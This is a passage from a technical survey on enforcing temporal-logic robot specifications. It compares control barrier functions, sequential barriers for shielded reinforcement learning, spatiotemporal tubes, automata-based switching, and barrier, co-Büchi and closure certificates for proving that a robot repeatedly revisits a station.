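With a union, a robot can also get stuck in a region that later closes. *Control Barrier Functions with Actuation Constraints under Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Buyukkocak, Aksaray and Yazıcıoğlu, 2022) gives an example in which a robot on a line starts at 5. It must reach either 3 or below, or 7.5 or above, within 5 seconds, and then 9 or above between 10 and 15 seconds. Two earlier barrier methods, one of them extended to handle "or", sent the robot to 3 because it was closer, even though 7.5 is on the way to 9. The detour only took extra time and effort here, but with a tighter second deadline, the region around 3 would close before the robot could leave it.

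Wiltz and Dimarogonas exclude formulas that need this kind of foresight. They assume that every local peak of the barrier stays above a fixed positive value, so no region that the robot might choose can close. They also assume large inputs and concave functions h. Concavity rules out disc-shaped obstacles, because the function that measures distance from a disc is convex. In their simulation, three robots completed a task with several choices, such as which two of them would meet, within the 60 seconds allowed. Each control input took 16 milliseconds to compute on average, less than the 20 milliseconds between updates.

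*Control Barrier Functions for Disjunctions of Signal Temporal Logic Tasks* (Charitidou and Dimarogonas, 2023) uses a smooth maximum with deadlines and derives conditions on a linear α that make the result a valid barrier. Where the gradient is zero, the barrier condition reduces to ∂b/∂t ≥ −α(b), which a steep enough α satisfies if b is well above zero. The smooth method needs only one optimisation problem but restricts α, whereas the nonsmooth method needs a problem for each tied barrier and its command can jump.

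Some rules offer too many choices to list. For example, "at least 5 of these 10 conditions must hold" is an "or" over 252 groups of five. In *Combinatorial Control Barrier Functions*, Ong, Lee and colleagues (2025) enforce such rules, including nested ones, with only the original 10 constraints and without shrinking the safe set. They demonstrate the method on a multi-robot patrol.

### One after another: a budget of travel time

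Suppose the robot must visit both A and D within 30 seconds, in either order. A conjunction of two shrinking discs would require it to be in both at the 30th second, which is impossible. Deletion doesn't help because both windows end at the same time. The robot needs a schedule that gets it to one station early enough to reach the other.

Buyukkocak and colleagues build this schedule into the barrier. For a robot that follows velocity commands up to a top speed, they start by giving each task a barrier equal to the time left minus the time needed to reach the task's target. For R3 and a top speed of 1, the barrier is (15 − t) − (d − 5), where d is the distance from the centre of A. It protects the same disc of radius 20 − t as before.

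For a sequence of targets, the barrier also subtracts the travel time between them:

b = time left for the last target − time to reach the first target − worst-case travel times between successive targets

There is one such barrier for each target after the first, and the filter enforces the smallest of these along with the first target's own barrier. Suppose the robot must go to A and then D. The trip to A takes 5 seconds, and the worst-case trip from A to D takes 20, because it starts at the far side of A. At the origin, b is 30 − 5 − 20 = 5, so the robot has 5 seconds for other things and must reach A by the 10th second. When it arrives, the filter removes A from the list and D becomes the first target.

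The actual time can be much shorter than the worst case. A robot that enters A at its near edge and turns back needs only 10 seconds to reach D, so it could visit both stations in 15 seconds. If the limit were 20 seconds instead of 30, the method would reject both orders, because each could take up to 25 seconds. Buyukkocak and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss achievable tasks in this way.

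If the robot happens to reach a later target first, the rest of the sequence is still provably achievable. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which implies that leaving out a stop never makes the worst-case route longer.

This method can also enforce R4 for a mission of finite length. Each visit to A resets the time left to 90 seconds, and the planner inserts the next visit into a new sequence. The shield for R4 tracks the time left with its counter, but this method can keep the robot's position continuous instead of dividing it into a grid.

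In a test with six circular regions, the formula required repeated visits to one region, timed visits to others, a 10-second stay, and a choice between two places to finish. The sequential barriers computed the full trajectory in 0.48 seconds, compared with 2.29 and 9.24 seconds for two methods that optimise the trajectory as a whole. They used more control effort, totalling 20.29 compared with 14.65 and 17.03 for the other two methods.

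### Recharging while learning

Buyukkocak and colleagues later extended sequential barriers to moving targets in *Sequential control barrier functions for mobile robots with dynamic temporal logic specifications* (2024). In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (March 2026), Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray used them to constrain a reinforcement learner's actions. The robot's task is to reach and monitor a goal region, and the formula requires it to leave regularly to recharge. The learner proposes a velocity, and a quadratic program adds the smallest correction that keeps the schedule achievable.

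The robot's model is x' = u + w, where w is an unknown disturbance with a known maximum size. Each charger's maximum speed is also known, but not its path. The barrier is therefore designed for the worst case, in which the charger moves away at full speed for all the remaining time and the disturbance slows the robot as much as it can. When several sequences are workable, the planner gives priority to those with fewer repeat visits, which leaves the learner more time to explore.

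Yüksel and colleagues tested two formulas in simulated episodes of 300 time steps.

| Task | Satisfied during training |
|---|---|
| Visit either of two moving chargers at least once in every 90 steps | 99.56% |
| Reach a first moving target within 60 steps and a second between steps 150 and 180, stay 10 steps at each, and visit a moving charger at least once in every 110 steps | 95.2% |

The first task is R4 with a choice of two moving stations. A learner without such requirements earned more reward because it never had to leave the goal region. The second task had a lower success rate because its deadlines were tighter and its randomly moving targets could drift far apart.

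These rates fall short of a guarantee. At 99.56%, about one episode in 230 breaks the rule. Yüksel and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to slightly late arrivals, which the slack variable permits. When the robot's speed limit leaves no input that satisfies the barrier condition, the program relaxes it to

b' + γb ≥ −ε

If b starts at zero or above, it then never falls below −ε/γ, as with the slack variable for conflicting tasks. Since b is measured in time, they interpret this to mean that the robot can be at most ε/γ time steps late. With γ = 0.5 and ε = 1, for example, it could be up to 2 steps late.

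The slack variable thus replaces "arrive by the deadline" with "arrive at most ε/γ late". The program chooses ε during the run, and the theorem sets no limit on it in advance. After a run, a designer can use the largest slack to bound how late the robot was, but cannot guarantee beforehand that it will never be more than 2 steps late. The designer would need that guarantee if the battery ran out at step 90.

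The model is also too simple for robots that have to turn or brake. They need a different estimate of travel time, and Yüksel and colleagues leave a full analysis of them to later work.

### The planner does the automaton's job

A sequential barrier enforces an order of tasks that must be found separately. Buyukkocak and colleagues check every order and choose among those that the robot can complete on time. Five tasks have 120 orders, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Each "or" adds alternative sequences, and their number can grow exponentially. The check usually happens once, before the robot starts, but recurring tasks like R4 require new sequences while the robot is running.

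While the robot moves, the list of remaining tasks serves as its memory, as the automaton's state does in a shield. The barrier keeps the current list achievable, and the planner and the list's update rules determine what the robot has done and what comes next.

This division of work depends on deadlines, because the barrier compares travel time with the time left. It therefore cannot enforce R5 unless a deadline is added.

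## Nested timed formulas and barriers built from tubes

A sequential barrier works from a list of tasks with known deadlines. When one temporal operator sits inside another, there may be no such list, because the inner time window has no fixed start. Two examples, where a and b stand for any two regions:

- The stay rule, F[0,10] G[0,5] A: within 10 seconds, the robot must begin a 5-second stay in station A.
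- The follow-up rule, G[0,42] (a → F[6,7] b): whenever the robot is in a during the first 42 seconds, it must be in b between 6 and 7 seconds later.

Lindemann and Dimarogonas's method for "always" requires the window's start and end times to be known. Under the stay rule, the window can open at any time from 0 to 10 seconds. The designer can guarantee the rule by choosing 10 in advance and enforcing G[10,15] A. But a robot that has already satisfied the rule by staying in A from second 5 to second 10 must then stay another five seconds. The follow-up rule is harder because every moment the robot is in a opens a new window for b, so the deadlines depend on where the robot goes.

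The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* notes that later work extended the recipes to some nested formulas with "until" and "and". A general method has to handle the unknown start times.

### A tree of reachable sets

Yu, Tan and Dimarogonas (2023), in *Continuous-time control synthesis under nested signal temporal logic specifications*, work through a formula from the inside out and compute a set of states for each operator. For "always", the set contains the states from which some permitted input keeps the system in the inner set throughout the operator's time window. For "eventually", it contains the states from which some permitted input brings the system into the inner set during that window. The sets form a tree, with the set for the whole formula at the root.

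For the stay rule and a robot with a top speed of 1, the set for G[0,5] A is A itself, since a robot in A can stop there. The set for the whole rule is the disc of radius 15 around A's centre, from which the robot can reach A within 10 seconds. The origin is 10 units from that centre, so the robot can satisfy the rule from there.

Each temporal operator then gets a time-varying barrier. In this example, both barriers keep the robot inside a disc of radius 15 − t until the 10th second, after which the barrier for the stay keeps it in A until the 15th. If the robot enters A early, for example at 6 seconds, the controller records that the stay has begun and shifts the barrier's schedule 4 seconds earlier. The robot can then leave at 11 seconds instead of 15. But once the stay is recorded, the robot can no longer pass through A at 6 seconds and come back at 9 for its stay, although the rule allows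 that.

The reachable sets account for input limits, so the tree can be used to rule out an option before the run. In one simulation, a robot with limited speed had two ways to satisfy a nested formula, but according to the sets, only one was within reach from the starting point (−20, −5). The robot succeeded with that option, while the quadratic program had no solution with the other. Yu and colleagues also tested a wheeled robot that has to turn, and computed its reachable sets numerically with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability.

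The theorem assumes that the quadratic program has a solution at every moment. For control-affine systems, a solution is guaranteed when no two barriers are active at once, but overlapping barriers can conflict and leave the program without one.

The method also makes some formulas stricter by moving every "or" outside the "always" that contains it. For example, the follow-up rule says that at every moment the robot is either outside a or will be in b 6 to 7 seconds later. After the change, the robot must either stay out of a for the whole mission or keep visiting b whether or not it enters a.

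The tree makes "always eventually" stricter still. One example is G[0,1] F[2,3] μ, part of a larger formula in Yu and colleagues' tests. The robot can satisfy it by touching the region only once, at exactly 3 seconds, because that moment is 2 to 3 seconds after every moment of the first second. The tree's definition uses one common delay for the whole outer window, so it requires the robot to stay in the region for a full second. Every trajectory that satisfies the tree still satisfies the formula, but the equivalence that Yu and colleagues state does not hold here. For R4 on a mission whose outer window lasts 210 seconds, the tree would require an unbroken 210-second stay in A.

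*Disturbance Rejection Control under Nested Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Peng, Yan and colleagues, 2026) replaces "always eventually" with a list of times when the robot must be in the required region. For G[0,15] F[2,5] μ, the shortest list is 5, 8, 11, 14 and 17 seconds. These times are close enough together that one falls in every window, and the robot can leave the region between them.

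They also avoid computing reachable sets. The barrier for an outer operator is the inner operator's barrier plus a straight line in time, whose slope and height the designer chooses. The controller can handle a disturbance whose maximum size is unknown. But the barrier condition allows inputs of any size, so a steep line may require the robot to move faster than it can.

### A moving ball

In *Control Barrier Functions for the Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic*, Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025) look for a spatiotemporal tube, a moving region chosen so that every trajectory inside it satisfies the whole formula. This replaces building a barrier one operator at a time. Their tube is a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t).

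The designer first chooses some basic functions of time, such as 1, t and t². The centre's coordinates and the radius are weighted sums of these functions, and the weights are the unknowns.

An optimisation problem then finds the weights. It describes a trajectory in the tube as

x(t) = c(t) + λ r(t) s

where the unit vector s gives a direction from the centre, and λ, between 0 and 1, gives the distance from the centre as a fraction of the radius. The problem is to make η as small as possible subject to

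r(t) ≥ r_min − η and ρ(x) ≥ −η

where r_min is the smallest radius the designer wants and ρ is the formula's robustness. A negative η means that both conditions hold with room to spare.

These conditions must hold for infinitely many times, directions and fractions, so the method checks a finite sample dense enough that every combination lies within ε of a sampled one. The method also needs a Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how fast the conditions can change between samples. If the best η satisfies η + Lε ≤ 0, the conditions also hold between the samples. With L = 2 and ε = 0.05, for example, η must be at most −0.1.

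The last step turns the ball into a barrier:

b(x, t) = 1 − ‖x − c(t)‖² / r(t)²

The barrier equals 1 at the centre of the tube and 0 on its edge, and a quadratic program keeps it non-negative. It has the same form however deeply the formula's operators are nested, because an earlier optimisation has already accounted for the formula.

For the stay rule, one suitable tube is a moving ball with radius 1 and centre (0.8t, 0). The ball starts around the robot at the origin and moves towards A at 0.8 units per second. From the 10th to the 15th second, its centre is at most 2 units from A's centre, so the whole ball is at least 2 units inside A's edge.

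Das and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. A wheeled robot had to reach either of two regions between 6 and 7 seconds and a goal between 14 and 15 seconds, avoiding an obstacle throughout. A quadrotor had to patrol around a building. After each visit to one of three regions, it had to be in the next one 6 to 7 seconds later. This requirement applied for 42 seconds, after which the quadrotor had to reach a goal between 48 and 50 seconds. In the published trajectories, both vehicles complete their tasks.

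They also compared computation times on four smaller tasks. The methods compared include funnel control, which keeps a robustness value between moving bounds, and the box-shaped tubes from *Approximation-free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Spatiotemporal Tubes* (Das, Choudhury and Jagtap, 2025). These tubes bound each state variable separately and come with a controller that needs no model of the dynamics. All times are in seconds.

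| Task | Ball tubes | Box tubes | Mixed-integer program | Predictive control | 2019 barriers | Funnel control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start a 5 s stay in each of two regions within 10 s; avoid a third (stlcg-1) | 0.499 | 4.933 | 46.093 | 52.435 | not applicable | not applicable |
| Start a 5 s stay in one region within 10 s; avoid two others (stlcg-2) | 0.426 | 8.743 | 84.814 | 101.280 | not applicable | not applicable |
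| Visit each of two regions within 10 s (stlfrag-1) | 0.416 | 0.205 | 6.905 | 7.458 | 3.774 | 0.142 |
| Visit one region within 10 s (stlfrag-2) | 0.351 | 0.317 | 6.954 | 4.561 | 3.930 | 0.147 |

The ball tubes were about 90 to 200 times faster than mixed-integer programming on the nested tasks, but slower than funnel control and the box tubes on the tasks without nesting.

### Does the proof cover the full class?

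The "full class" in the title means formulas whose time windows are all finite. The tube is defined only up to a final time, so it can enforce R4 for a mission of fixed length but cannot enforce R5.

Input limits do not enter the proof. The quadratic program places no bound on the input, and the proof assumes that the program has a solution without showing that one exists. On the edge of the ball, the barrier condition becomes

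n · x' ≤ n · c' + r'

where n is the unit vector from the centre to the robot. In other words, the robot may not move outward faster than the edge does. If the robot obeys velocity commands up to a top speed, it can manage this everywhere on the edge only if that speed is at least the centre's speed plus the rate at which the radius shrinks. The tube for the stay rule meets this condition at a top speed of 1, but nothing in the optimisation ensures that other tubes will.

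A wheeled robot could not always satisfy the condition, even with unlimited speed. Suppose the ball has a constant radius and moves east, and the robot is at the ball's western edge, facing north. The edge is moving east, but the robot cannot move east at that instant, so no command satisfies the condition.

Das and colleagues leave input limits to future work. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) describes tube controllers given by explicit formulas as often unable to enforce these limits and unsuitable for robots that cannot move in every direction. It instead trains a neural network, with outputs inside the limits, by rewarding it for staying near the middle of the tube. However, the reward does not guarantee that the robot will stay in the tube.

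The robustness condition also covers fewer trajectories than the definition of a tube, which includes every trajectory inside it. The optimisation and its proof keep s and λ fixed over time, so they cover only trajectories that keep the same relative position in the ball, such as always halfway to the northern edge. A robot under the barrier filter can drift from one side of the ball to the other.

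A one-dimensional example shows that this matters. Let the formula be

G[0,10] (x ≥ −0.1) ∨ G[0,10] (x ≤ 0.1)

and let the tube be the interval from −1 to 1 throughout. A trajectory with a fixed relative position is then constant. If it is at zero or above, it satisfies the first option with a margin of at least 0.1, and if it is at zero or below, it satisfies the second. With enough samples, the method would accept this tube. But a robot that moves from −0.5 to 0.5 stays in the tube and breaks both options, with a robustness of −0.4.

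Finer sampling cannot fix this, because it only adds more trajectories with fixed relative positions in the tube. The box tubes have the same weakness. It arises when different positions in the tube satisfy the formula through different options or at different times. If the designer fixes the options and times first, the formula only constrains where the robot is at each moment, and checking the whole ball against those constraints covers every trajectory. The example does not show that the robot's or the quadrotor's tube was wrong, but their guarantees need this extra check.

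### A thin tube for every bounded formula

Making the tube thin enough also closes the gap. Akella, Badithela and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Continuity of Signal Temporal Logic Robustness Measures*, start from one trajectory c that satisfies the formula. If another trajectory x is never more than δ away from c, then

ρ(x) ≥ ρ(c) − Lδ

A shift of δ changes each condition's value h by at most Lδ. STL's operators only change signs or take minimums and maximums, which cannot enlarge the difference, so the bound also holds for nested formulas. Every trajectory within ρ(c)/L of c therefore satisfies the formula, however it moves inside the tube.

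In the stay rule's tube, the centre's trajectory has a robustness of 3, and L is 1 because h measures distance. Any radius up to 3 is therefore safe. In the one-dimensional example, the safe radius around zero is only 0.1.

Akella and colleagues turn this tube into a barrier that equals the one from Das and colleagues with r = ρ(c)/L, up to a constant factor. Their proof assumes that the inputs are unbounded and can push the state in every direction.

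A tube that starts thinner and widens does not need that assumption. Suppose the system can produce the trajectory c with permitted inputs, and that two nearby states under the same input move apart at a rate of at most K times their distance, as they do for reasonably smooth dynamics. Let the radius be r(t) = r₀e^(Kt). If the robot copies the inputs that produced c, its distance from the centre grows by no greater a proportion than the radius does. Then b never falls, so some permitted input always satisfies the barrier condition. The designer only has to choose r₀ small enough that the final radius is at most ρ(c)/L.

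So if a system can satisfy a bounded formula with positive robustness, some time-varying barrier guarantees that it does, even with limited inputs. The exception is a formula that the system can only just satisfy. For example, if R3's deadline were 5 seconds, a robot with a top speed of 1 could only reach A's edge in time, and the tube would have no width.

The tube may be too thin to be useful, though. With K = 1 and a 15-second mission, a ball that ends with radius 3 starts with a radius of about one millionth. A controller that steers back towards the centre can often keep a much wider tube.

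Even a wide tube excludes some behaviour that the specification allows. Under the stay rule, a robot may wait at the origin for almost 5 seconds and then drive to A at full speed. By the 4th second, the centre of the example tube is 3.2 units from the origin, so the robot cannot wait that long in the radius-3 version. If the robot may choose between stations A and D, a tube around a path to A rules out D. The designer therefore has to choose the order of visits, which alternatives to take and the approximate timing before the run.

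Jagabathula and colleagues consider it an advantage that a controller in a tube needs only the state and the time, not the history. The controller can ignore the history because the tube already fixes the choices that would otherwise depend on it.

### Are time-varying barriers enough?

Das and colleagues wrote that the obstacle to enforcing general STL is "the lack of a synthesis methodology", not barrier functions themselves. Five months later, Yüksel and colleagues wrote in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* that standard barriers, including time-varying ones, "become insufficient" for nested operators, disjunctions and moving targets.

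Das and colleagues are right that a suitable barrier exists for bounded formulas with known, fixed regions. The thin tube provides one, however deeply the formula is nested and however many times it contains "or". Finding a good tube remains a synthesis problem, which their method does not yet fully solve because its proof has gaps.

Yüksel and colleagues are right that their learner should be able to explore, use whichever charger is convenient and change the order of visits during the run. A single tube drawn in advance would remove most of that freedom.

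A tube drawn in advance may not guarantee success when targets move. Suppose A can drift in any direction at up to 0.5 units per second, and the robot has to be in A at the 15th second. By then, A's centre may have moved 7.5 units, but its radius is only 5, so no point is certain to be in A. A robot with a top speed of 1 can still succeed by chasing A, since it closes the initial 5-unit gap at 0.5 units per second or faster. The barrier has to treat A's current position as part of the state, as the sequential barriers do.

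Sequential barriers offer more freedom but support a narrower specification language. Yüksel and colleagues allow one temporal operator inside another, which covers R4 and the stay rule. Their syntax does not allow an "or" between a plain condition and a timed one inside an "always", so it excludes the follow-up rules that the quadrotor's tube encodes.

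## Tasks that repeat for ever: automata combined with barriers

The barrier methods described so far all rely on a final time or on a deadline for the next visit. R5, which requires the robot to return to station A infinitely often, has neither. Rules about outside events raise a similar problem. If a robot has to go to a certain point whenever an alarm sounds, the designer cannot know when or how many times it will sound.

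A common solution is to split the endless task into short ones and use an automaton to track progress through them. Each transition of the automaton becomes either a reach-avoid task that the robot must complete or a move that it must never make, and barriers enforce both.

### R2 and R5 in one automaton

Unlike a safety automaton, a Büchi automaton can represent R5. It reads infinite traces, has one or more accepting states, and accepts a trace if it can pass through an accepting state infinitely often.

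R2 and R5 together require the robot to stay out of zone B until it has visited A, and to keep returning to A. An automaton with three states is enough to encode both requirements.

| Automaton state | Next state | Forbidden | Job of the barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A not yet visited | "in A", when the robot enters A | entering B | keep the robot out of B and bring it to A by a chosen time |
| In A (accepting) | "away", when the robot leaves A | nothing | none beyond R1 |
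| Away from A | "in A", when the robot enters A | nothing | bring the robot back to A by a chosen time |

The shrinking disc for R3 can enforce the task in the top row by itself, because it leads the robot to A and never touches B. Once the robot is in A, the filter drops this barrier, and the robot may enter B from then on.

Each time the robot leaves A, the filter switches on a new barrier. Suppose the robot's top speed is 1 unit per second and the filter allows 30 seconds per trip. After s seconds away, the robot must be within 35 − s units of A's centre. That leaves time to visit B, which is about 7 units from A at the nearest point, and return. Every trip ends, so the robot either settles in A or comes back infinitely often. R5 holds in either case.

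A fixed limit of 30 seconds would make this a stricter version of R4. But the robot still obeys R5 if the learner may take 30 seconds for the first trip, 60 for the second, 90 for the third and so on. The filter only has to set some limit before each trip begins.

### Where one task ends and the next begins

A barrier guarantees its task only if the robot starts inside the barrier's set. A robot that follows velocity commands can begin a new trip from anywhere in A, but a robot that has to brake may arrive in a state from which the next task is impossible.

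The vehicle from the earlier example, which can brake at 1 m/s², must first reach the 8-metre mark and then stay short of a gate at 10 metres. If the first barrier depends only on position, the vehicle may arrive at the mark at 3 m/s. It then needs 4.5 metres to stop but has only 2, so the second barrier is negative from the moment it switches on. The designer can prevent this by requiring the vehicle to reach the mark at no more than 2 m/s.

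In general, every state in which a task can end must be a state from which the next task can start. For a rule that repeats for ever, this must also hold from the last task back to the first. A shield checks this automatically when it removes losing states from its game, but designing barriers one at a time does not include this check.

### Events that the robot does not control

A method for continuous-time robots comes from Gundana and Kress-Gazit, in *Event-Based Signal Temporal Logic Synthesis for Single and Multi-Robot Tasks*. Their language, event-based STL, adds true-or-false events such as alarms to STL. One of their examples is

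G(alarm → F[0,10] (‖x − (5, 5)‖ < 1))

Whenever the alarm is on, the robot must come within 1 unit of the point (5, 5) in the next 10 time units. The outer G has no time window, so the rule applies for ever.

Before the run, the method removes the time windows from the formula and translates the resulting ordinary LTL formula into a Büchi automaton. Each condition on the robot's position becomes a label that records the condition's time window. During the run, the method picks a transition of the automaton that fits the current events and switches on the barriers for the labels on that transition. It picks again when an event starts or stops, or when the robot has made the transition's label true.

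The barriers come from a template. For "eventually" with a window from a to b, a condition h(x) ≥ 0, and a barrier that switches on at time t₀ with the robot at x₀, the template is

b(x, t) = h(x) − h(x₀) + h(x₀)(t − t₀ − a)/(b − a)

where the b in the last fraction is the end of the window. If the alarm sounds while the robot is at the origin, this gives a disc around (5, 5) whose radius shrinks from 7.1 to 1 over 10 time units. The robot needs a speed of about 0.6. For R3, the template gives a disc of radius 12.5 − t/2 around A's centre, so the robot can wait at the origin for 5 seconds before it has to move.

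The alarm example also shows how a hand-over can fail. A robot that is 30 units from (5, 5) when the alarm sounds needs a speed of 2.9. If its top speed is 1, it can comply only if it is already within 11 units when the alarm sounds. Another barrier could keep it within that distance while the alarm is off. A shield would impose this limit automatically, because its game includes an environment that sounds the alarm at the worst moment.

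Gundana and Kress-Gazit also describe a task for four robots. Each robot must first come close to a given point within a set time window, and all four must stay more than 0.3 units apart. When an "approach" event occurs, two of the robots have 10 time units to gather near a point. When an "align" event occurs, the other two have 10 time units to turn to a given heading. Planning with the automaton is centralized, but each robot computes its own control from the positions of the others. The method assumes that the robots can move in every direction and that events last longer than the interval between samples.

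This language can express R4 without an end date by replacing the alarm with a condition that is always true. It cannot express R5, because every "eventually" needs a time window. The method also generates the robots' motion instead of correcting a learner's commands.

### Committing to a guess about the future

Büchi automata are often nondeterministic, meaning the same label can lead from one state to several next states. The automaton accepts a trace if at least one series of choices satisfies the acceptance condition, and the right choice may depend on what happens later. This isn't a problem when checking a complete trace, but a controller has to choose before it knows what will happen later.

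Suppose a robot must return to A infinitely often if the alarm sounds infinitely often. If the alarms eventually stop, the robot satisfies this rule whatever it does. To cover that case, a nondeterministic automaton can move at any time to an accepting state that means "no more alarms", which has no transition for another alarm. A controller that makes this move and stops visiting A is stuck if the alarm sounds again, even though the robot could still obey the rule.

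Choosing between goals can cause the same problem. If the rule is to return infinitely often to A or infinitely often to station D, an automaton may pick one at the start. If A then closes, a controller that picked A has failed, even if the robot could still go to D.

Gundana and Kress-Gazit describe their method as sound but not complete, so it may find no strategy when one exists. The automaton also contains no time windows, so the method can check only through the barriers whether the robots have enough time for a transition. If the robots have no input that satisfies the barriers, the algorithm stops. It notifies the user when it finds a task infeasible, before or during the run.

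A deterministic automaton has only one next state for each label, so the labels read so far determine its current state. However, deterministic Büchi automata cannot express every omega-regular property. Other deterministic automata can, but their acceptance conditions require some states to recur for ever and others to occur only finitely often. An ordinary barrier can show that a system never enters a region, but not that it enters the region only finitely often.

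### Proving R5 for a controller that is already fixed

Research on "finitely often" has mostly dealt with verification, which means proving that a system with a given controller obeys the rule. The system moves in discrete steps, x(t+1) = f(x(t)). For safety, the proof can be a barrier certificate, a function B that is at most zero at every starting state and positive at every unsafe state. B also never increases from one step to the next, so the system never reaches an unsafe state. (The signs are the reverse of those for control barrier functions.)

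One can prove R5 by ruling out its violation, in which the robot eventually leaves A and never returns. A Büchi automaton can recognise this violation with two states, "watching" and "gone", where "gone" is accepting. While the robot is outside A, the automaton may move to "gone", which represents the assumption that the robot will never return. It can stay there only as long as the robot stays outside. R5 therefore holds if no run of the system and the automaton together is in "gone" infinitely often.

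An early method, by Wongpiromsarn, Topcu and Lamperski, tries to show that the automaton can never reach its accepting state. *Closure Certificates* (Murali, Trivedi and Zamani, 2024) calls this the state-triplet approach and explains why it is conservative. The method splits each path to an accepting state into pairs of consecutive transitions and looks for a barrier certificate that rules out one pair on each path. The certificate must show that no state with the label of the first transition ever leads to a state with the label of the second.

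For R5, the transitions into "gone" and from "gone" to itself both have the label "outside A", so the certificate would have to separate the states outside A from themselves, which is impossible. The method therefore cannot prove R5 with this automaton, even if the robot satisfies R5.

The method can also fail for R2. Suppose the robot always goes to A first and then to B, and passes through states outside both zones on the way from A to B. To prove R2, the method would have to show that no state outside both zones ever leads to B, whatever the robot did before. The states between A and B do lead to B, so the proof fails even though the robot obeys R2. Each certificate covers only two transitions and does not account for the earlier part of the run or the system's actual starting states.

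Unrolling the automaton once, so that it distinguishes early visits to the accepting state from later ones, helps by adding the pairs of labels that occur when a run leaves the accepting state and returns. Murali and colleagues prove that unrolling again adds no new pairs. The method therefore cannot handle a system that visits the accepting state three times and then never again.

Jagtap, Soudjani and Zamani used the same approach to verify stochastic systems in 2018. *Formal synthesis of stochastic systems via control barrier certificates* (2020) extended it to synthesizing controllers. As Murali and colleagues point out, this line of work treats the Büchi automaton as if it read finite traces. The aim is to keep the system from ever reaching the accepting state, even though a finite number of visits would do no harm.

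### Counting the visits

A counter can turn "finitely often" into a safety property. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Co-Büchi Barrier Certificates for Discrete-Time Dynamical Systems*, choose a limit k and look for a function B(x, i), where i is the number of earlier visits to the region. The function has to meet four conditions:

- B(x, 0) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x, k) > 0 at every state in the region.
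- B(f(x), i) ≤ B(x, i) if x is outside the region.
- B(f(x), i + 1) ≤ B(x, i) if x is inside the region and i < k.

B starts at or below zero and never increases as the state and the counter change together. Visit k + 1 cannot happen, because the counter would then be at k and B would have to be positive. With k = 0, the conditions reduce to those of an ordinary barrier certificate. If the search fails for one value of k, the algorithm tries the next.

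For R5, with "gone" as the region, the certificate shows that the robot is never outside A for more than k steps in a row. With one step per second and k = 90, that is R4. The method proves R5 by proving a version with a deadline, but the designer doesn't have to supply the deadline because the search finds it.

Murali and colleagues also argue that a certificate exists whenever the system visits the region only finitely often. Their proof uses the largest number of visits over all runs, which may not exist. For example, let a number x start above 0 and no higher than 1, and double at each step until doubling would take it past 1, when it moves to 1 and stays there. Every run visits the region below 1/2 only finitely often, but runs that start closer to 0 stay there longer, so no single k bounds the number of visits for every run. The argument holds when all runs share a bound.

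In one test, a room cools from between 30 and 35 °C towards 17 °C. The triplet method failed because the room does move from the hottest temperature band into the next one. A co-Büchi certificate of degree 3 with k = 4, found after a 1.5-hour search, proved the property. A different solver was faster on two oscillator models, taking about 5 minutes to find a degree-6 certificate with k = 3 for a model with two variables, and about 20 minutes to find a degree-4 certificate with k = 2 for a model with three.

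### From single states to pairs of states

Closure certificates need no limit chosen in advance. They are functions T(x, y) of two states, with T(x, y) ≥ 0 whenever the system can get from x to y. For safety, there are three conditions:

- T(x, f(x)) ≥ 0, which covers a single step.
- If T(f(x), y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0, which extends this to any number of steps.
- T(x₀, y) ≤ −ξ for every starting state x₀ and unsafe state y, for some fixed ξ > 0.

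A barrier certificate describes which states the system can reach, whereas a closure certificate describes which states it can reach from each state. The idea of closure certificates comes from the transition invariants that Podelski and Rybalchenko introduced for computer programs.

Suppose that a system starts at 1, 3 or 5 and always jumps to 0, and that 2 and 4 are unsafe. A polynomial barrier certificate has to change sign between each consecutive pair of numbers from 1 to 5, so no quadratic works. But the linear function T(x, y) = −y is a closure certificate, because it is zero when y is 0 and negative when y is 2 or 4.

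To show that the system visits a region only finitely often, T must be bounded, and the condition on unsafe states gives way to another. If the system might reach y from its starting state x₀, and then y″ from y, with both y and y″ in the region, then

T(x₀, y″) ≤ T(x₀, y) − ξ

Each visit to the region lowers T(x₀, ·) by at least ξ, but T(x₀, ·) is never negative at a state the system reaches from x₀, so the visits must stop. If T never exceeds T_max, there can be only about T_max/ξ visits. Closure certificates therefore also imply a bound on how long the robot stays away from A, but nobody has to guess this bound before the search.

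Murali and colleagues proved that a closure certificate exists whenever the triplet method succeeds. For a one-variable oscillator, they found a linear closure certificate in about 10 minutes, although no linear barrier certificate exists. For two heated rooms that start between 21 and 24 °C, they showed in about 1.5 hours that either room is at 26 °C or below only finitely often.

The drawback is that the number of variables doubles. For a system with three variables and a certificate of degree 4, the matrices in the search grow from about 10 by 10 to 28 by 28. The gap widens with more variables or a higher degree.

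### Several simple functions instead of one complicated one

A search covers only functions of a chosen form, such as polynomials up to degree 4. If it finds none, researchers usually raise the degree, which quickly exhausts a computer's memory. Two papers from 2026 use several low-degree functions instead.

In *Vector Certificates for ω-Regular Specifications*, Oumer, Murali and Zamani (2026) let each function in a closure certificate draw on the others. The condition that extends the certificate from one step to many uses a weighted sum of all the functions instead of a single function. If the region has several parts, each part can have its own function that decreases there.

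They also define vector ranking functions, which depend on one state instead of a pair. Each function stays non-negative along every run, never increases, and falls by at least a fixed amount at each visit to the region. Because all of them must fall at every visit, different functions cannot cover different parts of the region.

The table gives the lowest degree found and the computation time. The first two systems had to avoid unsafe states. The three-variable oscillator had to visit a region only finitely often. The populations in the predator-prey model had to pass through two regions and then settle in a third.

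| System | Single closure certificate | Vector closure certificate | Functions of one state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by quarter turns, 2 variables | degree 5, 48 s | degree 3, 19 s | barrier certificate: degree 5, 25 s |
| Van der Pol oscillator, 2 variables | degree 5, 1,263 s | degree 4, 119 s | barrier certificate: degree 5, 69 s |
| Kuramoto oscillator, 3 variables | none up to degree 4 | degree 3, 391 s | vector ranking function: degree 3, 50 s |
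| Predator-prey model, 4 variables | none up to degree 4 | degree 3, 3,003 s | vector ranking function: degree 5, 210 s |

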